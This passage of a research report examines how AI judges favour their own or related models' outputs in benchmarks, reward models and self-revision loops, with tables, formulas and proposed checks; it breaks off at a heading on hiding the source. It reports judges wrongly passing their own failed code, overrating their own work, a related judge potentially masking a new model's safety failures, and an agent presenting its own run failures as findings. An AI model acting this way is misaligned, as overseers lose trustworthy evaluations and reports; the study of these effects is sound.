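The answer key has by far the largest effect. When o3-mini checked the keys of the mathematics tests, it judged about 12% of the answers wrong. If a model writes a 100-question key with 12 wrong answers and later repeats them all, it can score 100%, while a rival that answers every question correctly scores 88%.

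Yuan and colleagues attribute 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to wrong answer keys. These shares are rough because the three effects overlap. In mathematics, the effects add up to 0.137, more than the total bias of 0.103. The human-written tests are also an imperfect baseline, because some models had probably seen them in training, which would raise their scores on those tests and hide some of their self-bias.

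### The same benchmark with a different writer

Researchers can measure the writer's advantage directly by changing the writer and keeping the rest of the test the same. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with a benchmark of judging ability. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations about a source document and planted a flaw in one conversation of each pair, such as an answer that contradicts an earlier one. The 21 judges had to identify the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. The planted flaw determines the correct answer, so the scores don't depend on any grader's taste.

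GPT-5.5 came second on the test it had written. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from 11th to third. The other 19 judges, which included other OpenAI and Anthropic models, stayed in almost the same order. Writing the test therefore gave a model a clear advantage that did not extend to other models from the same company. The exact ranks are uncertain because the second ranking used only 107 pairs, none of them checked by people, compared with 652 for the first.

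Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in both versions. Tang and colleagues attribute its lead to judging ability, since it wrote none of the conversations. However, it had helped them draw up the list of flaw types, which stayed the same when the writer changed. A model might more easily apply categories it helped define. The researchers reviewed every category themselves, which limits this risk, but the experiment cannot rule it out.

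### Separating the writing from the grading

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of both writing and grading translation tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, and all three translated them into English. To isolate the effect of writing the texts, the researchers graded the translations with MetricX-QE, a Google scoring model that belongs to none of the three families. To isolate the effect of grading, they had the three models grade translations of human-written texts. The first row of the table shows how many places higher, out of three, each model ranked on its own texts than on the others' texts. The rest of the table shows how many places higher each model ranked itself than the other two ranked it.

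| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts only | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Grades the translations only | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Writes and grades | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Grading produced more bias than writing for all three models. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. The combined bias does exceed the bias from writing alone, but it exceeds the bias from grading alone only for Claude. The human-written texts also differ from the model-written ones, so subtracting one row from another does not give the exact share of the bias that comes from each step.

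Each model ranked itself first when it both wrote and graded the test. Claude came first on its own test and last on each of the others, so the winner depended on which model wrote and graded the test.

The writing bias may come from repetitive text. All three models used less varied vocabulary in Bemba and Aymara than human writers did, and each had its own pattern. The bias was smaller for the most varied quarter of each model's texts than for the least varied quarter. Gemini also translated one of its own Aymara texts, about mobile phones, into a sensible sentence even though the text had broken down into dozens of repetitions of one word. Such repairs can explain little of the bias, because Gemini's translations kept the repetition in 90% of its faulty Aymara texts, compared with 94% for the other two models' translations.

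These results may overstate the problem for tests in widely used languages. When the models translated from English into Bemba or Aymara, no model's self-bias exceeded 0.15 places. On chatbot prompts in English and Korean, Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias, although GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places higher than the other models ranked it.

How much of a model's advantage comes from writing the test, rather than grading it, depends on the test. In mathematics, a wrong answer key can give the model that wrote it a large advantage even if a program does the marking. Translation has no single correct answer, so the judge's preferences have more influence.

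### Yes-or-no criteria that a program can check

One might expect rubrics to limit favouritism, because the judge answers a narrow question for each criterion. Pombal and colleagues tested this with GPT-5, two Claude models and the nine open models whose self-recognition they studied. All 12 models wrote answers and judged every model's answers, including their own. The instruction-following test, IFEval, has 541 prompts with rules such as "no commas". For the programming test, LiveCodeBench, the judges predicted whether code would pass each of 5,685 unit tests. A program supplied the correct verdicts for both benchmarks.

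The table shows how often six of the judges passed an output on a criterion it had failed. In each cell, the first figure is for the judge's own outputs and the second for outputs from other families. The last column covers medical advice, where a panel of models supplied the reference verdicts.

| Judge | Instruction following | Programming | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.9% / 14.9% | 38.0% / 1.9% | 8.3% / 5.4% |
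| GPT-oss-120B | 24.1% / 18.5% | 19.9% / 3.3% | 8.4% / 8.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.9% / 36.6% | 29.7% / 16.6% | 3.1% / 3.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.1% / 70.6% | 77.8% / 57.9% | 17.0% / 24.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 80.0% / 61.7% | 6.3% / 7.6% | 10.2% / 9.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.0% / 87.6% | 52.3% / 50.9% | 38.0% / 34.5% |

In instruction following, several judges missed most failures, both in their own outputs and in those of other models. Eleven of the 12 judges were at least slightly more lenient towards their own outputs, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. GPT-5's figure is based on only 32 failed criteria.

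Favouritism is clearest in programming. GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own code had failed, about 20 times the rate for unrelated models. Some of this gap arises because GPT-5's code passed 94% of its tests, so its remaining failures were probably subtle. The researchers therefore counted only tests that both GPT-5 and a rival of similar ability had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own failed code as the rival's, depending on the rival.

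The control does not show whether GPT-5 favours its own code or misreads the problem twice, because the rival's code may have failed the same test for a different reason.

### Medical criteria

For medical advice, Pombal and colleagues used HealthBench. Humans wrote its criteria and no program can check them, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five models, one from each family, as the reference. Including a model from the judge's own family in the reference can hide some of the judge's bias. When the researchers left out OpenAI's model, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own answers at 1.67 times the rate for unrelated models' answers, up from 1.54 times.

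The researchers also compared each judge's overall scores with the panel's, after adjusting for the judge's general leniency. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. The other ten judges changed their own scores by −2.1 to +2.6 points. Of the twelve judges, six significantly raised their own scores, four significantly lowered them, and two showed no clear effect.

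Some criteria were more vulnerable than others. A regression estimated how much each kind of criterion increased a judge's leniency towards its own answers in particular:

| Kind of criterion | Multiplies the odds of undeserved credit for own answers by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Theme: communication | 6.5 | 1.1 to 38 |
| Theme: emergency referrals | 2.2 | 1.2 to 3.9 |
| Theme: global health | 2.1 | 1.1 to 4.1 |
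| Theme: complex responses | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Negative criteria, which deduct points for a fault | 1.08 | 1.01 to 1.16 |

The themes are compared with criteria that have no theme, and negative criteria with positive ones. The estimate for the communication theme is very imprecise. HealthBench also classifies criteria by the quality they assess, and those that assess communication quality showed no extra favouritism. The evidence on emergency referrals is firmer. It is also more worrying, because a judge that wrongly credits advice on referrals could hide a failure to send a patient to hospital.

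Rubrics seem to have little effect on the bias in medical grading. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight recent models ranked answers to 620 questions from doctors. With five criteria to score, judges placed their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Without the criteria, on a sample of 100 questions, the average gap was 1.26 places. The researchers have not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' judgments, so some judges may be right to rate their own answers highly.

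### What a panel of judges changes

Pombal and colleagues also had the largest or strongest judge from each of the five families vote on every criterion. In programming, the panel was 4.2 times as likely to wrongly pass a test that GPT-5 had failed as one that an unrelated model had failed, down from 20 times when GPT-5 judged alone. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's code, the ratio fell from 1.8 to 1.3. In instruction following, no judge's ratio fell significantly.

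A vote cannot cancel errors that most of the judges share. Even on criteria that every model had failed, the judges agreed more than chance would predict, which means they tended to miss the same failures. The researchers say panels benefit mainly from accurate judges, but their analysis does not test this. It predicts the average of the members' individual bias ratios, not the bias ratio of the panel's vote, and finds that more accurate members have higher ratios.

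### When a few points reverse a ranking

Suppose model A deserves a score of 70 and model B deserves 72. A judge that favours A by 3 points gives A 73 and B 72, which reverses their order. In general, if B deserves d points more than A and the judge favours A by f points, A scores higher whenever f is greater than d.

Adding more questions would not correct the order. If each question is marked right or wrong, the sampling error in the gap between the models is about 2 points with 1,000 questions and 0.2 points with 100,000, so on the larger test A's false lead of 1 point looks reliable. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same argument about MT-Bench, where correcting for GPT-4's biases as a judge changed the models' estimated abilities without any new data.

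Three points is more than many of the gaps in real rankings. These are the panel's HealthBench scores for the 12 models that Pombal and colleagues tested:

| Model | Score | Lead over the next model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2 | 8.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 63.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.6 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57.2 | 0.1 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 57.1 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8 | 2.1 |
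| Qwen 3 4B | 51.7 | 1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47.7 | 7.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.0 | 0.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 39.2 | – |

Eight of the 11 gaps are smaller than 3 points. GPT-5's favour towards itself would exaggerate its lead but not change its rank, since it is already well ahead. Using Gemma 3 4B as the only judge would distort the scores much more. It overrates itself by 10.9 points and underrates GPT-5 by 12.5, so the two would come out almost level, at 58.6 and 58.7. Much of this distortion probably comes from poor judgment, because Gemma 3 4B was the least accurate of the 12 judges on HealthBench.

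A capable judge can also distort the ranking of closely matched models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, GPT-5.6 Sol picked its own answers over those of its seven rivals in 89.5% of comparisons, which gives it an average rank of about 1.7. The other seven judges gave the same answers an average rank of about 4.7. Five of the eight models had average ranks within 1.25 places of one another, so a benchmark that relied on Sol alone could easily change their order.

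### When a developer's model grades its successor

Safety and behaviour tests often measure how frequently a model does something unacceptable, such as deceiving a user. Developers commonly use an existing model as the judge when they test a new one. The absolute score matters here as well as the ranking, because a developer may release a model only if its failure rate is below some limit. If the judge misses a share m of the failures and raises no false alarms,

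reported failure rate = true failure rate × (1 − m)

Suppose a developer's new model fails in 6% of scenarios and a rival's model fails in 5%. If the judge is a model related to the new one, and it misses 40% of the new model's failures but 10% of the rival's, the measured failure rates will be 3.6% for the new model and 4.5% for the rival. The new model would appear safer even though it fails more often, and it would pass a test that allows a failure rate of up to 4%.

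These rates are invented, but there is some evidence from programming that a judge can miss a relative's failures. GPT-5 was more likely to wrongly pass failed code from GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, than failed code from unrelated models. The size of the effect is unclear because Pombal and colleagues report a ratio of about 12 in one comparison, but their head-to-head figures imply about 4. On HealthBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly stricter with its relative than with unrelated models, so a developer cannot assume that its judge will be lenient with its own models.

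Anthropic found little favouritism in its strongest judges when it varied only the name of the model under test. That experiment does not show whether a judge overlooks failures because it would make the same mistakes itself. A developer could test this by collecting human-confirmed failures from its own models and from others, then comparing how often the judge misses those in each group.

If a related model writes the scenarios, the test may also leave out kinds of misconduct that neither the writer nor the new model recognises, and a better judge would not help. In RankJudge, models related to the writer gained little, which is somewhat reassuring, but it tested how well models detect planted flaws rather than how they behave.

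Family bias matters less when a developer compares its own old and new models, since the judge is related to both. But if the developer changes judges between releases, an apparent improvement in safety may come from a more lenient judge, unless the new judge also grades the old model's outputs.

### What disclosure would let a reader check

A developer can at least name the exact models that wrote the questions, wrote the answer key or rubric, and graded the answers. Readers could then see whether any of them is related to a model under test. This would not expose preference leakage unless the developer also disclosed which models had supplied training data. Publishing the judge's prompt would show whether it contained source labels.

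To measure how much a judge favours its developer's models, a reader needs the answers and the judge's verdict on each one. An outside judge could then grade the same answers, and the reader could compare how far the two judges differ on the developer's models and on other models. The other models are needed because a judge's raw scores can be misleading. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges did on a five-point scale, yet ranked them above 94% of its competitors' answers.

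According to the same study, about 119 answers scored by both sides would usually be enough for such a check to detect a bias of 0.3 standard deviations. Detecting a smaller bias would take more answers, and people would still need to check a sample to show which judge was right. If a safety test is too sensitive to publish, an outside evaluator could run the comparison and release only the judge's error rates for each model family.

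## Reward models and self-improvement loops

A biased grade used in training changes the model, whereas one in a benchmark only gives readers a wrong number. If a reward model scores answers with a certain habit slightly too high, training makes that habit more common, and the next round of training can start from the changed model.

### How a small bonus grows

Write the reward for an output y as its quality plus a bonus b for some trait of a producer, such as ending every answer with a summary:

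r(y) = Q(y) + b × T(y)

T(y) is 1 if the output has the trait and 0 if not. Developers seldom train for reward alone, because a model that does so can drift into strange text that happens to score well. They subtract a penalty for drift, so training maximises

average reward − β × drift

Drift here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's. A large β keeps the two models close. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard solution, though their β is the inverse of this one:

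new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. For two equally good outputs, one with the trait and one without, Q and Z cancel. Training therefore multiplies the odds of the trait by exp(b/β).

Suppose b equals β, and 10% of a model's outputs have the trait. The odds start at 1 to 9, or 0.11. One round multiplies them by e, about 2.72, which gives 0.30, or a share of 23%. What happens next depends on which model the penalty ties the new one to:

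| Rounds of training | Share with the trait, penalty tied to the previous round's model | Share with the trait, penalty tied to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 45% | 45% if the penalty is halved, otherwise 23% |
| 3 | 69% | 69% if the penalty is cut to a third, otherwise 23% |

When each round starts from the last round's model and the penalty covers only drift from that model, three rounds have the same effect as one round with a third of the penalty. A smaller bonus leads to the same drift over more rounds. If b is a tenth of β, the share rises from 10% to 10.9% in the first round and reaches 23% after ten.

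These illustrative figures assume that all outputs are equally good, the bonus stays the same from round to round, and training reaches the exact optimum. Real training usually stops earlier. If the trait makes an output worse by d points, training multiplies its odds relative to a better output without the trait by exp((b − d)/β), so training favours the worse output whenever the bonus exceeds the loss in quality.

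### Labels from a judge

A bonus can enter a reward model through its training labels. Instead of collecting human preferences, developers can have an AI judge choose between pairs of answers and fit the reward model to those choices. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in reward into a chance of winning:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If a judge picks the answer with the trait in a share h of equally good pairs, the fitted bonus is

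b = ln(h / (1 − h))

In the formatting test from *Judging the Judges*, the lowest rate among the four judges was 73%, which corresponds to a bonus of about 1.0. The human rate was 57%, which corresponds to a bonus of about 0.3. The judge's bonus is therefore about 0.7 larger than the one human labels would have given. With β = 1, this excess would double the odds of formatting.

A smaller penalty makes the theoretical effect larger. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024), a study of models that train on their own verdicts, uses β = 0.1, at which the same excess would multiply the odds more than a thousandfold. The models made only one pass through the data in each round, with small steps, so they would have stopped far short of such a change. The formula predicts the direction of the drift better than its size.

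Li and colleagues' experiments on preference leakage suggest that a judge's labels alone can pass some of its preferences to a model trained on them, though far less than text written by the judge does.

### What a reward model inherits from its base model

Even when developers train a reward model only on human labels, they start from an existing language model, which already assigns higher probabilities to some words than to others. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models, all built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. For each model, they took 54 questions, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and recorded the reward for every possible one-token answer.

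An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found that a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while a Llama-based one, trained by the same developer on the same preference data, preferred versions of "Freedom". The larger set of questions confirmed the pattern. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "friends". The preferences reversed when the questions asked for the worst thing ever, so the models were responding to the words' meaning and not just to how common they are.

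The difference was already present in the base models. Llama assigned higher probabilities to the achievement words and Gemma to the relationship words, both before and after chat training. Christian and colleagues also compared the chat versions directly, by treating the gap between their probabilities as a reward. Rearranging the training formula gives the reward that would turn model 1 into model 2:

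r(y) = β × [log π₂(y) − log π₁(y)] + constant

Here π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities that the two models assign to y. The researchers gave more weight to words that at least one model was likely to use, since the raw formula gives huge scores to nonsensical words that neither would use. In all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, the reward for turning Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love". The gap generally widened as the models got larger.

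To see whether preference data would remove the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. On one dataset of about 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed only during roughly the first third of training. On another dataset, about 100,000 preferences removed most of it, but reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after the same number. A striking gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 preferences, perhaps because the training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write.

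These results suggest how family bias could enter a reward model, though they concern values rather than producers. A reward model built on Llama may give higher scores to the kind of text that Llama-based models produce, which would be another form of the familiarity effect.

Christian and colleagues scored only single words, so their experiments cannot show whether this happens with whole answers. In a direct test, two reward models that differ only in their base, one Llama and one Gemma, would score the same set of answers, some written by Llama-based models and some by Gemma-based ones. If each reward model scored answers from its own family higher than the other reward model did, after adjustment for differences in scale, the base model would be the likely cause.

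### Style differences in the training pairs

The pairs of answers can also bias the reward model, even when every label is correct. Suppose a developer pairs answers from a strong model with answers from a weak one, and the strong model writes more lists. People prefer the strong model's answers for their content. But the labels don't record that reason, so the reward model may learn to reward lists too, which would give the strong model an undeserved advantage.

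*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) includes prompts for rewriting answers with more or less of a single habit, such as jargon or vagueness. For vagueness, one prompt has a model rewrite an answer to touch on many topics without much detail. Another asks for a more concrete version that covers one topic in depth, at roughly the same length. If the lengths weren't matched, a vague answer that covers more topics could win just by being longer.

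Zhou and colleagues made the test harder by giving the worse answer the more appealing style. They started with pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. A model then added a feature, such as a confident tone or attractive formatting, to the worse answer and weakened that feature in the better one. A judge that switches to the worse answer is responding to the feature. They tested 12 kinds of bias in both reward models and judges that write out their verdicts, and found substantial biases in both, although judges varied widely in which features swayed them.

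None of the 12 concerns which model produced an answer. The studies by Christian and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues show that reward models respond to inherited values and surface features, both of which differ between producers, but they do not measure how much a particular producer gains. To measure that, researchers would need to have reward models score answers from known producers and compare the scores with independent verdicts, as other studies have done for judges that write out their choices. The experiments on watermarks and reward scores come closest, but a watermark can also damage the text.

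### Why a loop changes what self-preference means

In a self-improvement loop, a model uses its own verdicts to choose what it learns from or keeps. In the simplest version, which involves no outside text, the model writes several answers, picks the best and continues from there.

When a model judges only its own outputs, a bonus for everything it writes has no effect. Every candidate gets the same bonus, so their order does not change, and in the training formula the bonus is absorbed by the normalizing term Z. Telling a judge that all the candidates are its own work should therefore matter less than it does when the judge compares its work with someone else's. Traits that vary among the candidates still matter. A model that scores its most typical phrasing higher will choose the most typical candidates, and repeated training can make its writing more uniform.

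The bonus for authorship returns when the loop compares the model's work with a person's or another model's. It also matters when the loop requires an absolute verdict, such as whether a draft is good enough to stop revising. In those cases, placing the draft in the model's own earlier turn can add the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found in GPT-5's reviews of its own code.

### A model that revises its own drafts

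In the best-known study of such loops, self-scores rose over ten rounds while the work hardly improved. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had six models translate sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, with 100 sentences per language. Each model then

1. listed the errors in its translation, with their type and severity;
2. wrote a revision based on that list;
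3. scored the revision, and kept it only if the score had gone up.

Scores ran from 0 for a perfect translation down to −25, with 1 point deducted for each minor error and 5 for each major one. Xu and colleagues define self-bias as the model's score minus the true score. For most translations, they approximated the true score with an automatic measure that compares a translation with a human reference. All six models overrated their own translations, and self-bias generally grew over the rounds.

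As a check, a graduate student scored 50 of the Yoruba translations from three of the models before and after revision. The table shows how many points higher each model scored its own translations than the student did.

| Model | Before revision | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The student found no measurable improvement in the translations. In one example, the source sentence described mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do. GPT-4 translated it as four rats "without diabetes that have developed diabetes", which both GPT-4 and the human rater scored −11. After two revisions, GPT-4 had changed the opening to "Presently" and the verb "added" to "elaborated", but had not fixed the mistake. GPT-4 now found no errors and gave itself a perfect score, while the human score remained −11.

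Revision did make the translations more fluent and easier to understand, according to another automatic measure. A judge that scores fluent text as accurate would therefore rate each round as an improvement, much as GPT-4 did with the mice.

Xu and colleagues tested whether models favour their own style by having GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase 100 translations from a separate translation system. GPT-4 and Gemini scored the original translations too low. They scored their own paraphrases higher relative to their true quality, mainly because the paraphrasing made the translations worse but the models judged it an improvement. This is some evidence that the two models are not simply lenient with every translation, but it does not establish that they recognised their own writing.

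### How much of the growth is favouritism?

The gap can grow even if a judge doesn't prefer its own style. The loop keeps a revision only when its score goes up, so it selects drafts that the judge has overrated by chance. Suppose a judge scores 11 equally good drafts, the original and ten revisions, and its scores are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 4 points. Ignoring the cap at zero, the highest score will be about 6 points too high, which is close to the 6.5 points by which GPT-4's gap grew.

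GPT-4 overrated its first drafts by 8 points before any revision. Random error cannot explain this initial gap, because no selection had taken place. The gap could reflect favouritism, general leniency or a failure to detect errors in a language GPT-4 reads poorly. A useful control would be to repeat the loop with a different but equally accurate model choosing the drafts. If the gap grew just as fast, selection would account for the growth, while the original model's bias toward its own output would better explain the growth if the gap widened more slowly under the control.

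Selection can also produce inflated scores in a single step. Xu and colleagues had three open models write up to 32 translations of each Yoruba sentence and choose the best, which is how a self-rewarding system gathers its training data. The table shows the average overrating of the chosen translation:

| Candidates per sentence | DeepSeekMoE | Mixtral | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.8 |
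| 4 | 16.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| 16 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 20.7 |
| 32 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

When a judge chooses from more candidates, it is more likely to find one it overrates, and any consistent preference it has can affect more of its choices. Suppose the candidates are equally good and a tenth of them have a trait the judge favours. Even a tiny preference is then enough for the judge to pick a candidate with the trait whenever there is one, so the trait appears in 34% of its choices from four candidates and 97% of its choices from 32. In practice, differences in quality and random errors would weaken the effect.

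### Training on one's own verdicts

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) turned this kind of selection into a training method. A model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them as an AI judge, and trains on pairs of answers ranked by those scores. The updated model then repeats the process. Wang and colleagues say the method's appeal is that it needs far fewer human labels, but nothing guarantees that the rankings are right.

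Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with about 7 billion parameters. Models of this size judge poorly when prompted for a verdict, and training on such verdicts lowered performance from the first round. The researchers therefore used a different score in their main experiments, the change in an answer's log probability since the start of training:

score = log π_now(y) − log π_start(y)

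An answer scores well if the model has become more likely to write it. The score can carry useful information, because the model has learned from human-written examples in the meantime. But it also reinforces changes the model has already made, so if a habit became more common in one round, answers with that habit will tend to score higher in the next.

CREAM, the correction that Wang and colleagues propose, uses disagreement between successive versions of the model as a warning. In each round, the model writes five answers to every prompt, and the current and previous versions both rank them. The consistency rate C is the share of answer pairs that the two versions put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. Five answers form ten pairs, so if the versions agree on eight pairs per prompt on average, C is 0.8.

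Ordinary training treats the model's top-ranked answer as certainly better than its bottom-ranked one. CREAM gives that ranking a weight of C and the reverse ranking a weight of 1 − C. When C is 0.8, the model learns to treat its top-ranked answer as 80% likely to be better. When C is 0.5, it learns nothing from the pair. Because C is an average, it lowers the model's confidence in every ranking from that round, not only the doubtful ones.

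The table shows average accuracy on five sets of questions about science, social situations and school mathematics, before self-training and after each of two rounds.

| Training method | Llama 3, start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama 2, start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| With an added penalty on drift | 80.2% | 81.0% | 81.8% | 49.4% | 48.4% | 48.1% |
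| CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| Outside reward model and answer labels | 80.2% | 83.1% | 82.1% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 59.4% |

Plain self-rewarding hardly helped the stronger model and made the weaker one, Llama 2, much worse. Penalizing drift prevented most of the damage to Llama 2, as expected from the formula for how a bonus grows. CREAM did better still, although it raised Llama 2's accuracy only about one point above its starting level.

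The plain method seems to have failed more because of noise than because of a stable preference for some trait, which should have made the rankings agree. Successive versions of Llama 3 put only 39% of pairs in the same order in the first comparison and 46% in the second, below the 50% expected from random rankings. Wang and colleagues call the problem "rewarding bias", by which they mean that the model is too confident when it ranks answers of similar quality, not that it favours one producer.

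For the same reason, CREAM offers little protection against a stable bias. If both versions of the model favour answers that end with a summary, their rankings agree and training keeps the preference. With CREAM, agreement rose to 73% and then 92%, so the correction became weaker. Some of that agreement reflected better judgment, because CREAM also ranked answers more accurately than the plain method. But its accuracy was no higher than about 70%, so the two versions must often have agreed on the same mistake.

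### Growth, plateaus and real gains

Whether a bias keeps growing depends partly on model size. In the translation loop, Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters increasingly overrated their own work in later rounds, while the 70-billion-parameter model's overrating began to level off after the fifth round. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models assess their own work more accurately.

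A plateau can also mean that a bias is near the maximum its measure allows. GPT-3.5 overrated its first translations by 19.6 points on a 25-point scale, so its gap could not grow as much as GPT-4's. Similarly, a trait's share of a model's outputs cannot exceed 100%. In the example with a bonus equal to β, the share gains 24 percentage points in the third round but only about 8 in the fifth, although training multiplies the odds by the same factor every round. Researchers who track only the share could wrongly conclude that the bias is weakening.

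A model's output can improve even as its bias grows. In another task, Xu and colleagues gave models about 30 concepts and asked for a text that used all of them, which a program can check. GPT-3.5 succeeded in about 2% of its first attempts and about 20% by the fifth round, but its own estimate of its success rose faster. The loop helped while the omissions were obvious, then stalled once the model could no longer find what was missing. GPT-4 started at about 40% and also stopped improving after the fifth round.

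This pattern suggests stopping self-revision once the model can no longer detect its remaining errors, since further rounds mostly raise its confidence. The model's own score cannot be used to find that point because it keeps rising afterward.

Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers may not apply to current models. Better judges will make fewer random errors and should gain more from each round, but they may also be harder to correct when they are wrong, as the stronger models were in the experiments by Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues.

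### Models that choose among research results

Recent models still overrate their own work on some professional tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models that did real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

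That preference could come from a lack of skill rather than favouritism. On research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings, and a judge with that weakness may not see why the human work is better. Roytburg and colleagues' substitution control could help separate the two explanations here too.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot study from an earlier round of the same project, in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models and misinterpreted the results. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer model from the same family might make the same assumption and accept that reading. Rerunning the failed cases with a higher limit would have exposed the error, whoever reviewed the report.

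In automated research, the risks of relying on a model's judgment depend on what it is deciding. When a model ranks its own results against one another, a general bias towards its own work cancels out, but the top result is likely to be one it has overrated. Running more experiments makes this worse unless the model repeats the best one on new data. When it compares its own idea with a human's, that bias can directly determine which one it picks. When it decides whether a result is ready to build on, leniency lets errors into later work.

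Errors of the last kind accumulate. Suppose a project depends on ten decisions in a row, and the model makes the right one 95% of the time. If its errors are independent and nobody corrects them, all ten decisions will be right in about 60% of projects. A bias that lowers the model's accuracy to 90% would reduce that share to about 35%, spoiling an additional quarter of all projects.

### Loops with an outside check

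A loop is much safer if it selects answers by something other than the model's opinion, such as a reliable test. Suppose the reward is 1 for an answer that passes the test and 0 for one that fails. Among answers that pass, style earns no bonus, so b is zero and the odds of any trait stay the same. A judge may still prefer its own wrong answer, but that answer fails the test and earns no reward.

Strong models still need such a check, though less often. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues tested models on knowledge questions and programming tasks, counting only pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. When the two largest Qwen and Llama models chose their own answer over a rival's, they were right 81% to 89% of the time. A self-improvement loop without a check would have kept the wrong answer in the other 11% to 19% of cases. On the programming tasks, running the tests would have easily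 caught those errors.

Outside feedback also fixed the translation loop. Xu and colleagues replaced the models' own error lists with lists from a program that had access to the human reference translation. The program marked each error's location, type and severity, but didn't give the correct wording. All three models they tested then improved over five rounds. In the example with the mice, GPT-4 had failed to identify the errors itself but could correct the sentence once they were marked, and its score from the human rater rose from −11 to −1 in two revisions.

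Self-rewarding shows a similar contrast. Llama 2 ended 19 points higher when trained with an outside reward model and correct answers from the tasks' own training data than when it relied on its own verdicts. Llama 3 did not benefit as consistently. Its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 78% to 81% in the first round with outside rewards, then fell to 76% in the second, while the version trained with CREAM reached 82%. An outside signal can still mislead training if it measures the wrong thing or if the model is optimized too heavily for it.

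Many systems combine a test with a judge's score for clarity or style. Suppose passing the test earns a reward P and the judge adds a bonus b for a trait it favours. As long as b is smaller than P, a wrong answer with the trait still becomes less likely relative to an equally clear correct answer without it. The test protects correctness, but it doesn't stop style from drifting, because among answers that pass, the odds of the trait still grow by a factor of exp(b/β) per round.

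The check must also be independent of the model. A model that writes its own tests can repeat a misunderstanding in both the test and the answer, like the models in the previous section that scored well against their own faulty answer keys. A proof checker is stricter, since it accepts a proof only if every step is valid. But it cannot check whether the formal statement expresses what the researcher meant, so a person still has to read the statement. In research without tests or proofs, the nearest equivalents are repeated experiments and human review. These are slower, and a model that can produce hundreds of results a day will quickly get ahead of them unless its developers limit which unchecked results it may build on.

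## What reduces the bias, and by how much

A test or a proof checker gives the same verdict regardless of who produced the work, but much of the work that AI judges grade has neither. An evaluator can then change what the judge sees, use a different judge or correct the scores afterwards. Source labels, wording and training shared by the producer and the judge can all bias the verdict, and each remedy addresses only some of these.

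### Hiding the source

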